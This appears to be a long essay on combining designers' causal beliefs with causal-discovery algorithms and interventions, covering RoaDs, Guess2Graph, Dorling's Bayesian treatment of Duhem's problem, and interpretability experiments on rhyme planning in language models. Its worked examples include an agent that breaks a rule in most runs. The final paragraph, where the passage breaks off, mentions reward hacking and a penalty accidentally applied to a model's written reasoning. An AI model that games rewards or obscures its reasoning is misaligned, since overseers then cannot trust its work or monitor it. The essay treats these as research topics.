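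The breast cancer study used real measurements, but its expert was another algorithm, which had learned separate graphs for the two diagnoses from half of the records. The method then sorted the remaining records by diagnosis without seeing the labels, and did better with the expert's input. This is evidence that the prior can carry information, but little evidence of how useful a doctor's beliefs would be.

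Unlike the other approaches so far, the method also allows for data that come from several groups with different causal graphs. Given such data, a method that looks for one graph will return a compromise that is true of none of the groups. The designers' graph could be right about some runs of a system and the discovered graph about the rest, as with the calculator's manager, which delegated in only some runs.

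### Letting the data grade each belief

Many experts will say only whether an arrow exists. *Robust Causal Discovery Under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents RoaDs, a method for this situation that estimates from the data how far to trust each statement. RoaDs isn't strictly Bayesian, since it computes no posterior, but like Bayesian methods it aims to give each belief the weight that the evidence supports.

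For each variable, RoaDs takes all the other variables that the expert has named or ruled out as direct causes. It predicts the variable from all of these together and records how much each one contributes. In linear systems, the contribution is a regression coefficient. In nonlinear systems, it is the drop in prediction accuracy after shuffling the possible cause's values. A required arrow loses its support if its source contributes almost nothing, and a forbidden arrow gains some support if its source contributes a lot.

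The search then has two goals, to fit the data and to agree with the reweighted beliefs. Earlier methods add the two together with a fixed weight, so a false belief influences the graph throughout the search. At each step, RoaDs looks for a change that serves both goals, and it stops when any change that would help one would harm the other.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with 20 variables, 40 true arrows and only 40 observations. They gave the algorithms 24 constraints, half about arrows that existed and half about arrows that did not, and then reversed 30% of them, so that about seven were false. The average numbers of errors in two of the settings were:

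| Method | Linear system | Nonlinear system |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 12.1 | 31.9 |
| Constraints enforced | 13.2 | 113.2 |
| RoaDs | 11.4 | 25.9 |

In the nonlinear system, enforcing the designers' constraints led the search to add more than 100 arrows, a far worse result than using no constraints. RoaDs benefited somewhat from the same flawed advice. But in a harder linear setting, where the amount of noise differed between variables, RoaDs made 32.7 errors while PC made 29.5.

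On the protein-signaling data that Ahn and colleagues also used, RoaDs recovered six of the 17 accepted arrows (35%), compared with four (24%) for the same search without an expert. The gain is modest, since the simulated expert started with about five of the true arrows before the errors were added.

A weakness of RoaDs is that it evaluates a variable's proposed causes by how well they predict it, and the variable's effects predict it too. If an expert reverses an arrow, the supposed cause will contribute a lot to the prediction, so RoaDs will keep the false constraint. The proof that RoaDs can sort true constraints from false ones doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a falsely named cause becomes independent of the variable once the correctly named causes are held fixed. Wang and colleagues concede that this assumption usually can't be checked without knowing most of the true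 graph. RoaDs should therefore be better at catching an imaginary connection than a reversed one. In *A Hybrid Algorithm for Learning Causal Networks using Uncertain Experts’ Knowledge*, Gonzales, Journe and Mabrouk (2022) had earlier proposed separate rules for conflicts about direction.

Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, run eight discovery algorithms on the same data and consult the expert where the algorithms disagree. If a majority of the algorithms connect two variables, the method accepts the connection, and the expert mainly settles its direction. On clean data, the method found a significantly larger share of the true arrows than the PC algorithm did in all 26 settings they compared, but its arrows were significantly more often correct in only one. When the expert did no better than chance, a simple vote among the algorithms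 gave a better graph.

### Would the data surprise the expert?

Bayes' theorem gives an answer even when the belief and the data strongly disagree. Suppose the designers of an agent believe that it breaks a certain rule in about a fifth of its runs, and are as confident as if they had seen 5 violations in 25 runs. They then watch ten new runs, and the agent breaks the rule in nine. The posterior mean is (5 + 9) / (25 + 10) = 0.4, which matches neither the designers' estimate of about 0.2 nor the observed rate of 0.9.

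Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, use the same numbers, without the agent, to show how an analyst can detect this. The first step is to calculate what the designers should have expected to see. If θ is the true rate of violations and π(θ) the designers' prior for it, then the probability they implicitly gave to seeing t violations in ten runs is

m(t) = ∫ P(t | θ) π(θ) dθ

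The second step is to add up m(t) over all outcomes that were no more probable than the one that occurred. For nine violations the total is 0.000117, or about 1 in 8,500, so the prior and the data are in conflict. For one violation the total is 0.74, so that outcome is unsurprising.

The statistician George Box proposed a similar check in 1980, which compares the whole dataset with what the prior and the model together predict. *A limit result for the prior predictive* notes that this confounds a test of the prior with a test of the model. Evans and Moshonov separate the two tests. The analyst first tests the model by asking whether the data would be surprising at every possible rate of violations. If the nine violations came in one unbroken sequence, for example, the runs may have influenced each other, in which case no single rate describes them. The analyst checks the prior only if the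 model passes, and uses just the total number of violations. Evans and Moshonov prove that once this total is known, the other details of the data have no bearing on whether the prior was reasonable.

It matters whether the prior or the model is wrong, because more data will correct only the prior. After 900 violations in 1,000 runs, for example, the designers' average would be 0.88, close to the truth despite their initial belief.

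The check can only catch confident mistakes. A designer who considers every rate equally likely also considers every count from zero to ten equally likely, so the data can never conflict with that belief. Some Bayesians see no need for the check, since they would not abandon an honest belief because of one surprise. Evans and Moshonov reply that other people who rely on the analysis should at least know about the conflict.

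For a causal graph, the equivalent question is how probable the observed correlations are, averaged over the graphs that the designers find credible. This probability also depends on the assumptions of causal discovery, such as the absence of hidden common causes. If those assumptions are false, the data may look improbable even though the designers are right.

### The Duhem problem

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in the early twentieth century. Scientists always derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments, background conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims must be false, but the failure doesn't show which one. An engineer who finds an unexpected arrow has the same problem. The designers may be wrong about the system, or one of the assumptions behind the discovery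 may be false.

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' theorem to analyze how astronomers responded to a failed prediction from Newton's theory. Astronomers had observed that the moon's motion was gradually speeding up. Laplace derived this effect from the theory, and his colleagues celebrated the result. Adams later found a mistake in the derivation, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter.

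To find out whether this was reasonable, Dorling estimated what an astronomer of the time would have believed. He gave Newton's theory, T, a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides, A, a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both were true, the observed result e was impossible. If A was true and T false, e had a very small probability ε, because hardly any rival theory predicted such an effect either. If A was false, e was 50 times as probable, whether or not T was true. The rest is arithmetic:

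- P(e | T) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50ε = 20ε
- P(e | not T) = 0.6 × ε + 0.4 × 50ε = 20.6ε
- P(e) = 0.9 × 20ε + 0.1 × 20.6ε = 20.06ε
- P(T | e) = 18ε / 20.06ε = 0.897
- P(A | e) = 0.6 × 0.1 × ε / 20.06ε = 0.003

The unknown ε cancels out. The probability of Newton's theory barely falls, while the probability of the assumption about tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003. On these figures, the astronomers were rational to keep Newton's theory.

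Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, warned that blame does not always fall on the less credible claim. He exchanged the two starting probabilities, so that the theory had 0.6 and the assumption 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the assumption, although more credible at the start, fell to 0.067. Newton's theory was protected mainly because its rivals could not explain the observation either. If a serious rival predicts the result, as in an experiment designed to decide between two theories, blame does fall more heavily on the less credible claim.

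### An unexpected arrow

An invented example shows how this works for causal discovery. The designers of an agent claim that a user's stated job title has no direct effect on whether the agent agrees to a request. Call this claim H, and let A be the independent claim that the assumptions of the discovery method hold. The method then outputs an arrow from job title to agreement.

If H and A are both true, the algorithm has a 0.05 chance of reporting the arrow by mistake. If A is true and H is false, it has a 0.8 chance of finding the real arrow. If A is false, it has a 0.5 chance of reporting the arrow whether or not H is true. The designers are 90% sure of H. The table shows how the finding changes the probabilities of the four combinations of H and A, first for a method that deserves little trust, with P(A) = 0.6, and then for a better one, with P(A) = 0.95.

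| H | A | Chance of the finding | Before (0.6) | After (0.6) | Before (0.95) | After (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.098 | 0.855 | 0.297 |
| false | true | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.175 | 0.095 | 0.529 |
| true | false | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.655 | 0.045 | 0.157 |
| false | false | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The probability of H is the sum of the probabilities in the two rows where H is true, and the same goes for A. With the weaker method, H falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and A from 0.6 to 0.27, so the designers can reasonably keep their belief and suspect the method. With the better method, H falls to 0.45 and A only to 0.83, so the designers should think it slightly more likely than not that the arrow is real.

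In both versions, most of the blame falls on the less credible claim. Dorling's condition explains this, because a real arrow makes the finding probable, as a serious rival theory would. The rule is only approximate. If H and A start out equally credible, at 0.9, H falls to 0.53 and A to 0.69, because a real arrow explains the finding better than a failed assumption does.

The table also gives a reason to look into A before arguing about H. If the team established that the assumptions hold, the probability of H would be 0.36, whatever value of P(A) it started with. If the team learned that they fail, the probability of H would return to 0.9, because the finding would then be no evidence about H.

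### Overconfident designers

The calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. If the designers give H a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90, the finding lowers it only to 0.90, even with the better method. The finding also lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.69, so the overconfident designers lose trust in a method that may be sound.

A second conflict makes this worse. Suppose the algorithm reports another arrow that the designers were 99% sure was absent, with the same chances as before, and that the assumptions either hold for both findings or fail for both. The probability of A drops to 0.20, and the probability of H goes back up from 0.90 to 0.96. After two contradictions, the designers are more confident of their first belief than they were after one, because they now think the method is broken. This reasoning is correct if they had good reason to be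 99% sure, but if they didn't, each new conflict will give them another reason to ignore the method.

Overconfidence of this kind is easy to find in language models that stand in for human experts. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked models about the arrows in a textbook network of eight variables and eight arrows. Asked about one pair of variables at a time, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named all eight true arrows along with about eleven false ones. Fewer than half of its claims were true, so an analyst who gave each one a probability of 0.9 would have been badly wrong. Verma and colleagues instead derive a graph from the data first, allow the model to leave an arrow undecided, and revise the beliefs with each new batch of data. These results don't show how well the designers of AI systems judge their own certainty.

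Mayo cites the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to give the hypotheses under consideration fairly low prior probabilities, which leaves room for explanations nobody has thought of. By that standard, Dorling's prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory was high.

### Likelihoods nobody has measured

Some of the numbers in the example have a basis. A false alarm rate of 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.8 are what statisticians conventionally aim for in a single test, and a team can estimate both for its own algorithm by simulation. The 0.5 has no such basis. It is supposed to cover every way in which the assumptions could fail, and these have very different effects. A hidden common cause tends to produce false arrows, whereas effects that cancel tend to hide real ones. With P(H) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.6, the result depends heavily on this number:

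| Chance of the finding if A is false | H after the finding | A after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

In the top row, the claim that was initially more credible is judged more likely to be wrong, and trust in the method rises. This is reasonable if the method's most likely failures hide arrows, because a method that had failed in this way would probably not have reported one. A team that entered 0.5 because it had no better estimate would have missed this.

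Mayo makes a similar objection to Dorling's whole approach. A Bayesian can justify any verdict about where the blame lies by choosing suitable probabilities. Swapping the numbers that Dorling gave to the theory and the assumption reverses his verdict. In her view, he has reconstructed the astronomers' decision without showing that it was right. She adds that the numbers are often impossible to obtain, because working out how probable a result would be if a theory were false means considering every alternative to the theory, including those nobody has yet invented.

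Dorling's defense is that rough numbers are enough if the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to them. His own conclusion largely does, since raising the starting probability of the assumption about tides from 0.6 to 0.99 still leaves Newton's theory at 0.75 and the assumption at 0.165. The conclusion about the job title does not, because H ranges from 0.47 to 0.81 depending on a number the team made up. The team can use the calculation to see which number matters most and try to measure it, for instance by simulating systems with hidden common causes and counting how often the algorithm draws a false arrow.

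Mayo goes further and excludes prior beliefs from the evidence altogether. On her account, a failed prediction counts against a theory only if the auxiliary assumptions have passed tests that would probably have exposed an error in them. Until then, she holds, nobody knows where the fault lies. She therefore objects that Dorling's figure of 0.003 amounts to refuting the assumption about tides, when the astronomers had only failed to rule out an error in it.

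Her example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when one set of measurements disagreed with Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. His belief did not count as evidence for supporters of Newton, and if anything made them more suspicious. A detailed analysis of the measurements did count, and it implicated the mirror.

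## The view that data should decide and experts only suggest

Some researchers would give an expert's causal beliefs no more weight as evidence than Mayo gives to Eddington's belief in Einstein's theory. They would let an expert suggest where an algorithm should search first, but would decide whether to keep a link in the causal graph only by testing it against the data.

The most developed version of this idea is Guess2Graph, which Hiremath and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. A false constraint can ruin a graph no matter how much data there is, so Guess2Graph lets the expert influence only the order of the tests.

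### Ordering the tests by a guess

PC tests its lines in an arbitrary order. If the tests never made mistakes, the order wouldn't matter. With limited data it does, because each line that PC removes changes which variables it can hold fixed later. Guess2Graph makes use of this:

1. The expert, who may be a person or a language model, guesses which variables are directly connected. No probabilities are needed.
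2. The algorithm sorts the lines into those missing from the guess and those present in it.
3. It tests the missing ones first, in random order, and then the others.
4. It removes a line only if a test finds the two variables independent, whatever the expert guessed.

The expert's false claim that task difficulty has no connection to tool calls, answer length or failure made PC wrong about all six pairs when it was imposed as a constraint. If the claim is treated as a guess, it only makes PC test the three lines from difficulty first. The tests find that difficulty is related to all three variables, so PC keeps the lines and can still hold difficulty fixed later.

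Doubtful lines are tested first because removing a false line makes later mistakes less likely. PC tests each line many times, and a single mistaken finding of independence removes a true one. If there are three neighbors that PC could hold fixed, it has eight combinations to test. If each test has a 5% chance of such a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a true line has a 66% chance of surviving all eight. If PC has already removed a false line to one of those neighbors, only four combinations remain, and the chance rises to 81%. Testing a true line first doesn't help in this way, because keeping it doesn't change any variable's neighbors.

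Hiremath and colleagues prove that moving a false line ahead of a true one never lowers the chance of getting every line right, and raises it if the two lines share a variable. A more accurate expert puts more of the false lines first, so the chance of getting every line right rises with the expert's accuracy.

### Three criteria and two algorithms

They set three criteria for using an unreliable expert safely, and built two algorithms to meet them.

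| Criterion | PC-Guess | gPC-Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: with unlimited data the result is correct, however bad the expert | met | met |
| Improvement: with limited data, a more accurate expert gives a better expected result | met within each round | met for the whole run |
| Robustness: above some level of expert accuracy, the guess does no harm on average | met within each round | met for the whole run |

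The level in the last row is one half, meaning the expert is at least as accurate as a coin toss at judging whether two variables are directly connected.

PC-Guess keeps PC's rounds, each of which holds one more variable fixed than the last. The proof doesn't extend from one round to the whole run, because early removals leave fewer variables to hold fixed later. This protects true lines, but it can also protect remaining false ones.

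The rounds also limit how much a good guess can help. Suppose that task difficulty and prompt length each affect both the number of tool calls and the chance of failure, and that tool calls have no effect on failure. Tool calls and failure will then appear independent only when difficulty and prompt length are both held fixed. Even if the expert correctly doubts the line between tool calls and failure, PC-Guess has to keep it through the first two rounds, where it leads to unnecessary tests on true lines. gPC-Guess drops the rounds and runs every test on one line before going to the next, so it can remove the doubtful line straight away. However, this means that it runs some tests early on that hold many variables fixed, and these are the least reliable.

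The third criterion is weaker than it sounds. The proof compares gPC-Guess with the same algorithm given random guesses, not with ordinary PC. An expert slightly better than chance will improve on random guessing, but a team might have done better still by running PC without an expert. Also, "better" in the proofs means a higher chance that every line is right. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, and an algorithm with an independent 98% chance of being right about each pair would get all of them right about 2% of the time. Hiremath and colleagues chose this measure because the effect of ordering on the number of errors was too hard to analyze.

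### How much the guesses helped

Their experiments therefore matter more than the proofs for anyone who would accept a few errors. They simulated linear systems with 20 variables, about 60 true lines and only 100 observations, and also drew samples of 100 from the protein-signaling data that other researchers have used. Simulated experts judged each pair correctly with a set probability. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of reported lines that are true with the share of true lines that the algorithm reports, and averaged each result over 30 trials.

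PC-Guess gained up to 5% and gPC-Guess up to 30%. On the protein data, gPC-Guess's score rose by more than 30 percentage points as the expert's accuracy went from chance to 100%. The top of that range matters little in practice, because an expert who is always right has already drawn the correct lines and doesn't need the data.

In the simulations, gPC-Guess overtook the other methods when the expert's accuracy reached about 0.7. In a system with 60 true lines among 190 pairs, such an expert would name 42 true lines and 39 false ones. The method can therefore benefit from a guess even when nearly half the lines it names are false, which is a point in its favor. Below 0.7, a team would have been better off with one of the other algorithms. With an expert who was wrong about every pair, scores fell by up to about eight percentage points, and the differences between methods shrank as the sample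 grew. Guidance helped more in larger systems. With a perfect expert, gPC-Guess led a standard version of PC by about seven points with five variables and by 18 with 30.

They also used a real language model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert on the protein data. Its guesses raised gPC-Guess's score by 15%, to about ten points above the baselines. gPC-Guess with Claude's guesses also scored higher than Claude's guesses alone.

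### Whether language models may supply arrows

A language model can answer questions about thousands of pairs of variables, more than any human expert would agree to answer. Researchers disagree about what an algorithm should do with the answers.

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues argue that a language model should only help direct the search for a causal graph. Its answers should not determine whether an arrow exists or which way it points, either directly or as a prior. One theoretical reason they give is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph makes each variable depend only on its direct causes. This argument is weak because any probability distribution over text can be broken down word by word, including one over truthful statements about causes.

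Their experiments are better evidence. They gave six models short texts describing a cause and its effect, with irrelevant words between the two. As the gap grew, the models found fewer true relationships and reported more false ones. The researchers also gave the models 100 observations of three variables as text and asked which variables were related. Scores fell to about the level of guessing once the numbers had many digits. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and an agent that can run code would pass the numbers to a statistics program instead of reading them.

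Wu and colleagues also explain why so many studies report good results. Researchers often test on textbook networks and write prompts whose background knowledge already states the answer. When Wu and colleagues replaced carefully edited prompts with general text from sources such as Wikipedia, GPT-4 made more errors, and most of these errors remained in the final graph even though the algorithm treated the model's answers as soft priors.

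They also object to soft priors in principle, arguing that a score for fit to the data and a score for agreement with the model are on different scales and can't meaningfully be added. Hiremath and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that soft priors sacrifice consistency. That conclusion is too strong. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of a graph's posterior probability is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, up to a constant, so adding the two scores is correct if both come from actual probabilities. The likelihood term also grows with the sample while the prior stays the same, so enough data will outweigh any prior short of certainty, wherever data can tell the graphs apart. The objection does hold against ad hoc bonuses for graphs that agree with the model. It also holds against methods that subtract a bonus from a test statistic but keep the usual cutoff, because the test's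 false alarm rate is then unknown.

Their own method uses an evolutionary algorithm, helped by a language model, to propose changes to a graph, and a conventional score to select which graphs to keep. But before the search starts, they also use the language model to exclude pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. This forbids arrows between those variables, which breaks their own rule. Guess2Graph would have used the same judgment only to test those pairs first.

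*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, co-written by PC's co-inventor Peter Spirtes, takes a stricter position. AI agents may check the data for missing values, explain what each algorithm assumes and help users read the result, but they may not supply arrows, priors or constraints, or alter the search. The main reason is that once a model's suggestions enter the search, nobody can tell afterwards whether an arrow came from the data, the model's training text or the wording of the prompt. Small steps that look helpful, such as dropping a variable or adjusting a threshold until an expected result appears, can have the same effect. The accompanying software, causal-learn+, therefore records agents' suggestions separately from users' decisions.

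Under this rule, Claude could not even have chosen the order of the tests for gPC-Guess, though Wu and colleagues would allow that. The rule does let a human user approve a constraint, which Guess2Graph would not. Approval makes clear who is responsible for a constraint, but a user who accepts an agent's suggestion without checking it adds no evidence.

### The case for using the answers

Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues, in *CausalFusion*, instead have a language model draw the whole graph. The model gets the names and descriptions of the variables, along with notes on what statistical tests can and cannot show. It proposes a graph, and software tests the graph against the data, listing the implied independences that fail and the arrows that seem unnecessary. The model then revises the graph and outputs a confidence score. This repeats until the score reaches a set level (0.80 in the experiments)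 or five rounds have passed.

They tried this on Amazon data about delivery stations that run out of capacity, and on a simulated online shop. The table shows how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the model's graph into the reference graph. Each entry gives the number for the model's first proposal, then the number for its final graph.

| Method | Amazon stations | Simulated shop |
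|---|---|---|
| PC | 25 | 20 |
| LiNGAM | 22 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 → 6 | 8 → 7 |
| Nova Pro | 6 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Nova Premier | 11 → 17 | 5 → 18 |

All three models beat both algorithms before receiving any test results. Test feedback then helped Nova Pro a little but made Nova Premier much worse, because Nova Premier weighted the tests far more heavily than its knowledge of the subject. It still reported a confidence of 1.00 on the Amazon data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent, producing 20 different graphs in 20 identical runs on the shop data in every round from the second onward.

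The Amazon result can't settle whether data should decide, even though it looks like strong evidence against the idea. Amazon's own experts drew the reference graph, and the study counts every disagreement with it as PC's mistake. Eight variables form only 28 pairs, so PC disagreed with the experts about nearly everything. In one logged round, the tests rejected 68% of the independences implied by Nova Pro's graph, although five of its six arrows were also in the experts' graph. Casadei and colleagues give no such figure for the experts' graph, so readers can't tell whether the data contradicted the experts too.

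The shop's true graph is known, so the models' lead there is real. But the researchers based the shop on typical business processes, such as advertising bringing visitors to a website, and a model can predict much of that from general information about how shops work. Designers of an AI system need help when the system does something unusual. A language model given only the names of the three agents in the calculator would presumably have answered that the manager delegates.

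Other studies support a limited use of the answers. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) turns a model's answers into priors and uses the data to set how much weight they get. This improved the ranking of true arrows above false ones by 0.089 on a medical dataset and 0.067 on an air-quality dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variables in a traffic dataset had no meaningful names for a model to interpret, so the researchers built the priors from correlations and similar statistics instead, and the gain was 0.002.

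Some of the success on well-known data could come from memorization. Casadei and colleagues avoided the protein-signaling dataset because models have probably been trained on its accepted graph, so Claude's help to gPC-Guess may have been partly recall. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids this problem by generating random graphs with variables from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims. The concepts are then familiar to a model from training, but it cannot have memorized the graph.

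### The limits of the guarantee

Guess2Graph's consistency guarantee holds only with unlimited data, and the calculator study had 122 runs at the point it examined. With so few runs, testing in a different order can produce a different graph. A good expert guess helps by improving the order, but the finished graph doesn't show that the expert influenced it. A team could check for this influence by repeating the search with random orders and seeing whether the disputed line appears in most of the resulting graphs.

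The promised gains depend on experts doing better than chance, which designers of AI systems may not do. The proofs also assume that an expert's errors are independent and equally common for true and false lines, but designers who misunderstand one component will probably be wrong about several of its connections. Experts may also report indirect effects when the algorithm needs guesses about direct ones. Tench and Demeester assume that people asked whether X causes Y will say yes even if the effect is indirect. If a vague instruction causes escalations only indirectly, a designer who says that it causes them is right, but Guess2Graph would treat the answer as a guess that the two are directly connected and test a false line late.

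Hidden common causes are a more serious problem, because the proofs hold only if there are none. Suppose an agent's unrecorded plan determines two of its tool calls, and the designers know from the code that the first call's output never reaches the second. The calls remain correlated whichever recorded variables PC holds fixed, so PC keeps a false line between them, and more data will only reinforce the error. The designers can only ask for the line to be tested early. When effects cancel, the tests can also remove a true arrow, even if the designers correctly object.

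PC-Guess and gPC-Guess also don't use what the designers know about direction, since the guess only affects which lines remain. If the tests leave instruction — query — result undirected, the algorithm doesn't use the fact that the instruction came first, even though passive data could never have supplied it. Hiremath and colleagues list combining their method with constraints as future work. This seems necessary for AI systems, because the order in which software runs is one of the few things its designers can be sure of.

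## The view that only intervention settles the matter

The fourth view treats both the designers' graph and the discovered graph as hypotheses, and holds that a disputed arrow stays disputed until someone changes its cause. Logging more runs cannot remove the false link that an agent's unrecorded plan creates between two tool calls, or establish whether a model's written reasoning shapes its choice or follows from it. An engineer who can alter the system can test both, by replacing the first call's output to see whether the second call changes, and by rewriting the reasoning to see whether the choice changes.

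### Why AI systems suit experiments

Suppose the agent has such a plan in half its runs. With the plan, it makes each of the two calls 90% of the time, independently of the other. Without the plan, it makes each call 10% of the time. In the logs, the second call then occurs in 82% of the runs that contain the first call and in 18% of those that don't. If the engineers instead make or block the first call themselves, at random, the second call occurs in half the runs either way:

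P(second | first) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(second | do(first)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Here "do" means someone set the variable from outside. The plan no longer determines whether the first call happens, so it can't make the two calls correlate. The engineers didn't need to record the plan or even suspect it existed.

Doctors rely on the same logic when they randomize a drug trial. But a patient can't both take the drug and not take it, so the trial only gives an average effect over a group. Economists can seldom randomize at all. Engineers can save an agent's state, run one copy with a change and another without it, and repeat this on thousands of inputs. If they also fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, any difference between the copies comes from the change. They can also hold the other variables at their recorded values, as the definition of an arrow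 requires, which is almost never possible with a patient.

Beliefs and discovery algorithms still have a use on this view, because someone has to decide which arrows to test first.

### Copying activations between runs

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Activation patching is an intervention on these numbers. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used it to find out where models store the rhyme of a couplet:

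1. Give the model a first line that ends in "fright", for example, so that it would normally end the second line with a word like "night". This is the clean run.
2. Give it a first line with a different rhyme, and save the activations. This is called the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the clean run, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the corrupted run.
4. Let the model write the second line, and count how often it ends with the corrupted run's rhyme.
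5. Do the same at other layers and tokens.

Before patching, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the rhyming word from an activation. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did well at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. An analyst with only this evidence might have drawn a causal arrow from the activation at the line break to the rhyme in all three models.

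Patching supported that arrow in only one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, where changing the line break's activation at the best layer switched the rhyme in 63% of lines. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break alone had an effect close to zero at every layer, even though the information was present there. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

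### Suppressing a feature

Patching replaces everything the network computes at one place, which is a blunt way to test a belief about a particular concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a finer method that Anthropic uses on its Claude models:

1. Train a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations from millions of "features", of which only a few are active at a time.
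2. Label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.
3. For a given prompt, trace back from the output word to the features that contributed most. The result is an attribution graph.
4. Return to the original model and suppress a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. A feature from another prompt can be injected by adding it.
5. Check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

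The attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about the original model. They chose the labels and groups before step 4, so the results of the intervention could not influence those choices.

### Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes

The best-known use of this method began with a mistaken belief. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan ahead when writing verse. A language model produces one word at a time, and they thought it would write most of a line without forethought and find a rhyme at the end. They expected a circuit with two parallel paths into the last word, one making it fit the meaning and the other making it rhyme.

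Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the attribution graph for "rabbit" were unexpectedly at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted the final word.

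The results of the interventions matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, and this affected the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

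Of these results, the suppression of "rabbit" is the most relevant to the original belief. Injecting "green" shows that a feature at the line break can control the ending, but the model had no plan to write "green" until the researchers put one there. Suppressing "rabbit" removed something the model had produced by itself, and both the ending and the middle of the line changed. The "rabbit" feature had promoted the comparison "like a", and without that feature, the model wrote a phrase that led to "habit". A model that looked for a rhyme only at the last word would not be expected to change the earlier words.

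Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the replacement model lacked the right features or Claude didn't plan. They also say that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. This evidence doesn't show that Claude always plans its poems. But the researchers started out believing that it improvises, and one well-tested case of planning is enough to refute that as a general rule.

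### The same question in other models

Claude's internals are not public, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment. In *What's the Plan?*, presented at the ICLR conference, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a less demanding intervention and applied it to 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines of each kind and subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They then added one and a half times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line.

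In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the gap. In every model, even without the change, the rest of the line led to the right rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind and occurs in much smaller ones than people had assumed.

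Maar and colleagues' measurements largely agree with those of Ma and Rui, who found an active planning site at the line break in only one model. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two groups seem to contradict each other because they define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count it as planning if a model attends to "wing" for every word it writes and chooses words that will lead to a rhyme, while Ma and Rui look for a separate place where the model has already prepared the rhyme. An intervention can establish which activation affects which word, but the researchers still have to agree on whether that counts as planning.

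The smallest models seem to behave more as Anthropic's researchers first expected. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B ended with "a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence that it had planned to. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to find the planning site in four open models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and couldn't. Even replacing the line break's entire activation at every layer changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. An arrow that experiments establish in one model may therefore be missing from another, so designers who adopt a new model would have to test for it again.

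### A penalty applied by accident

Researchers can also intervene during training, and someone at Google did so by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

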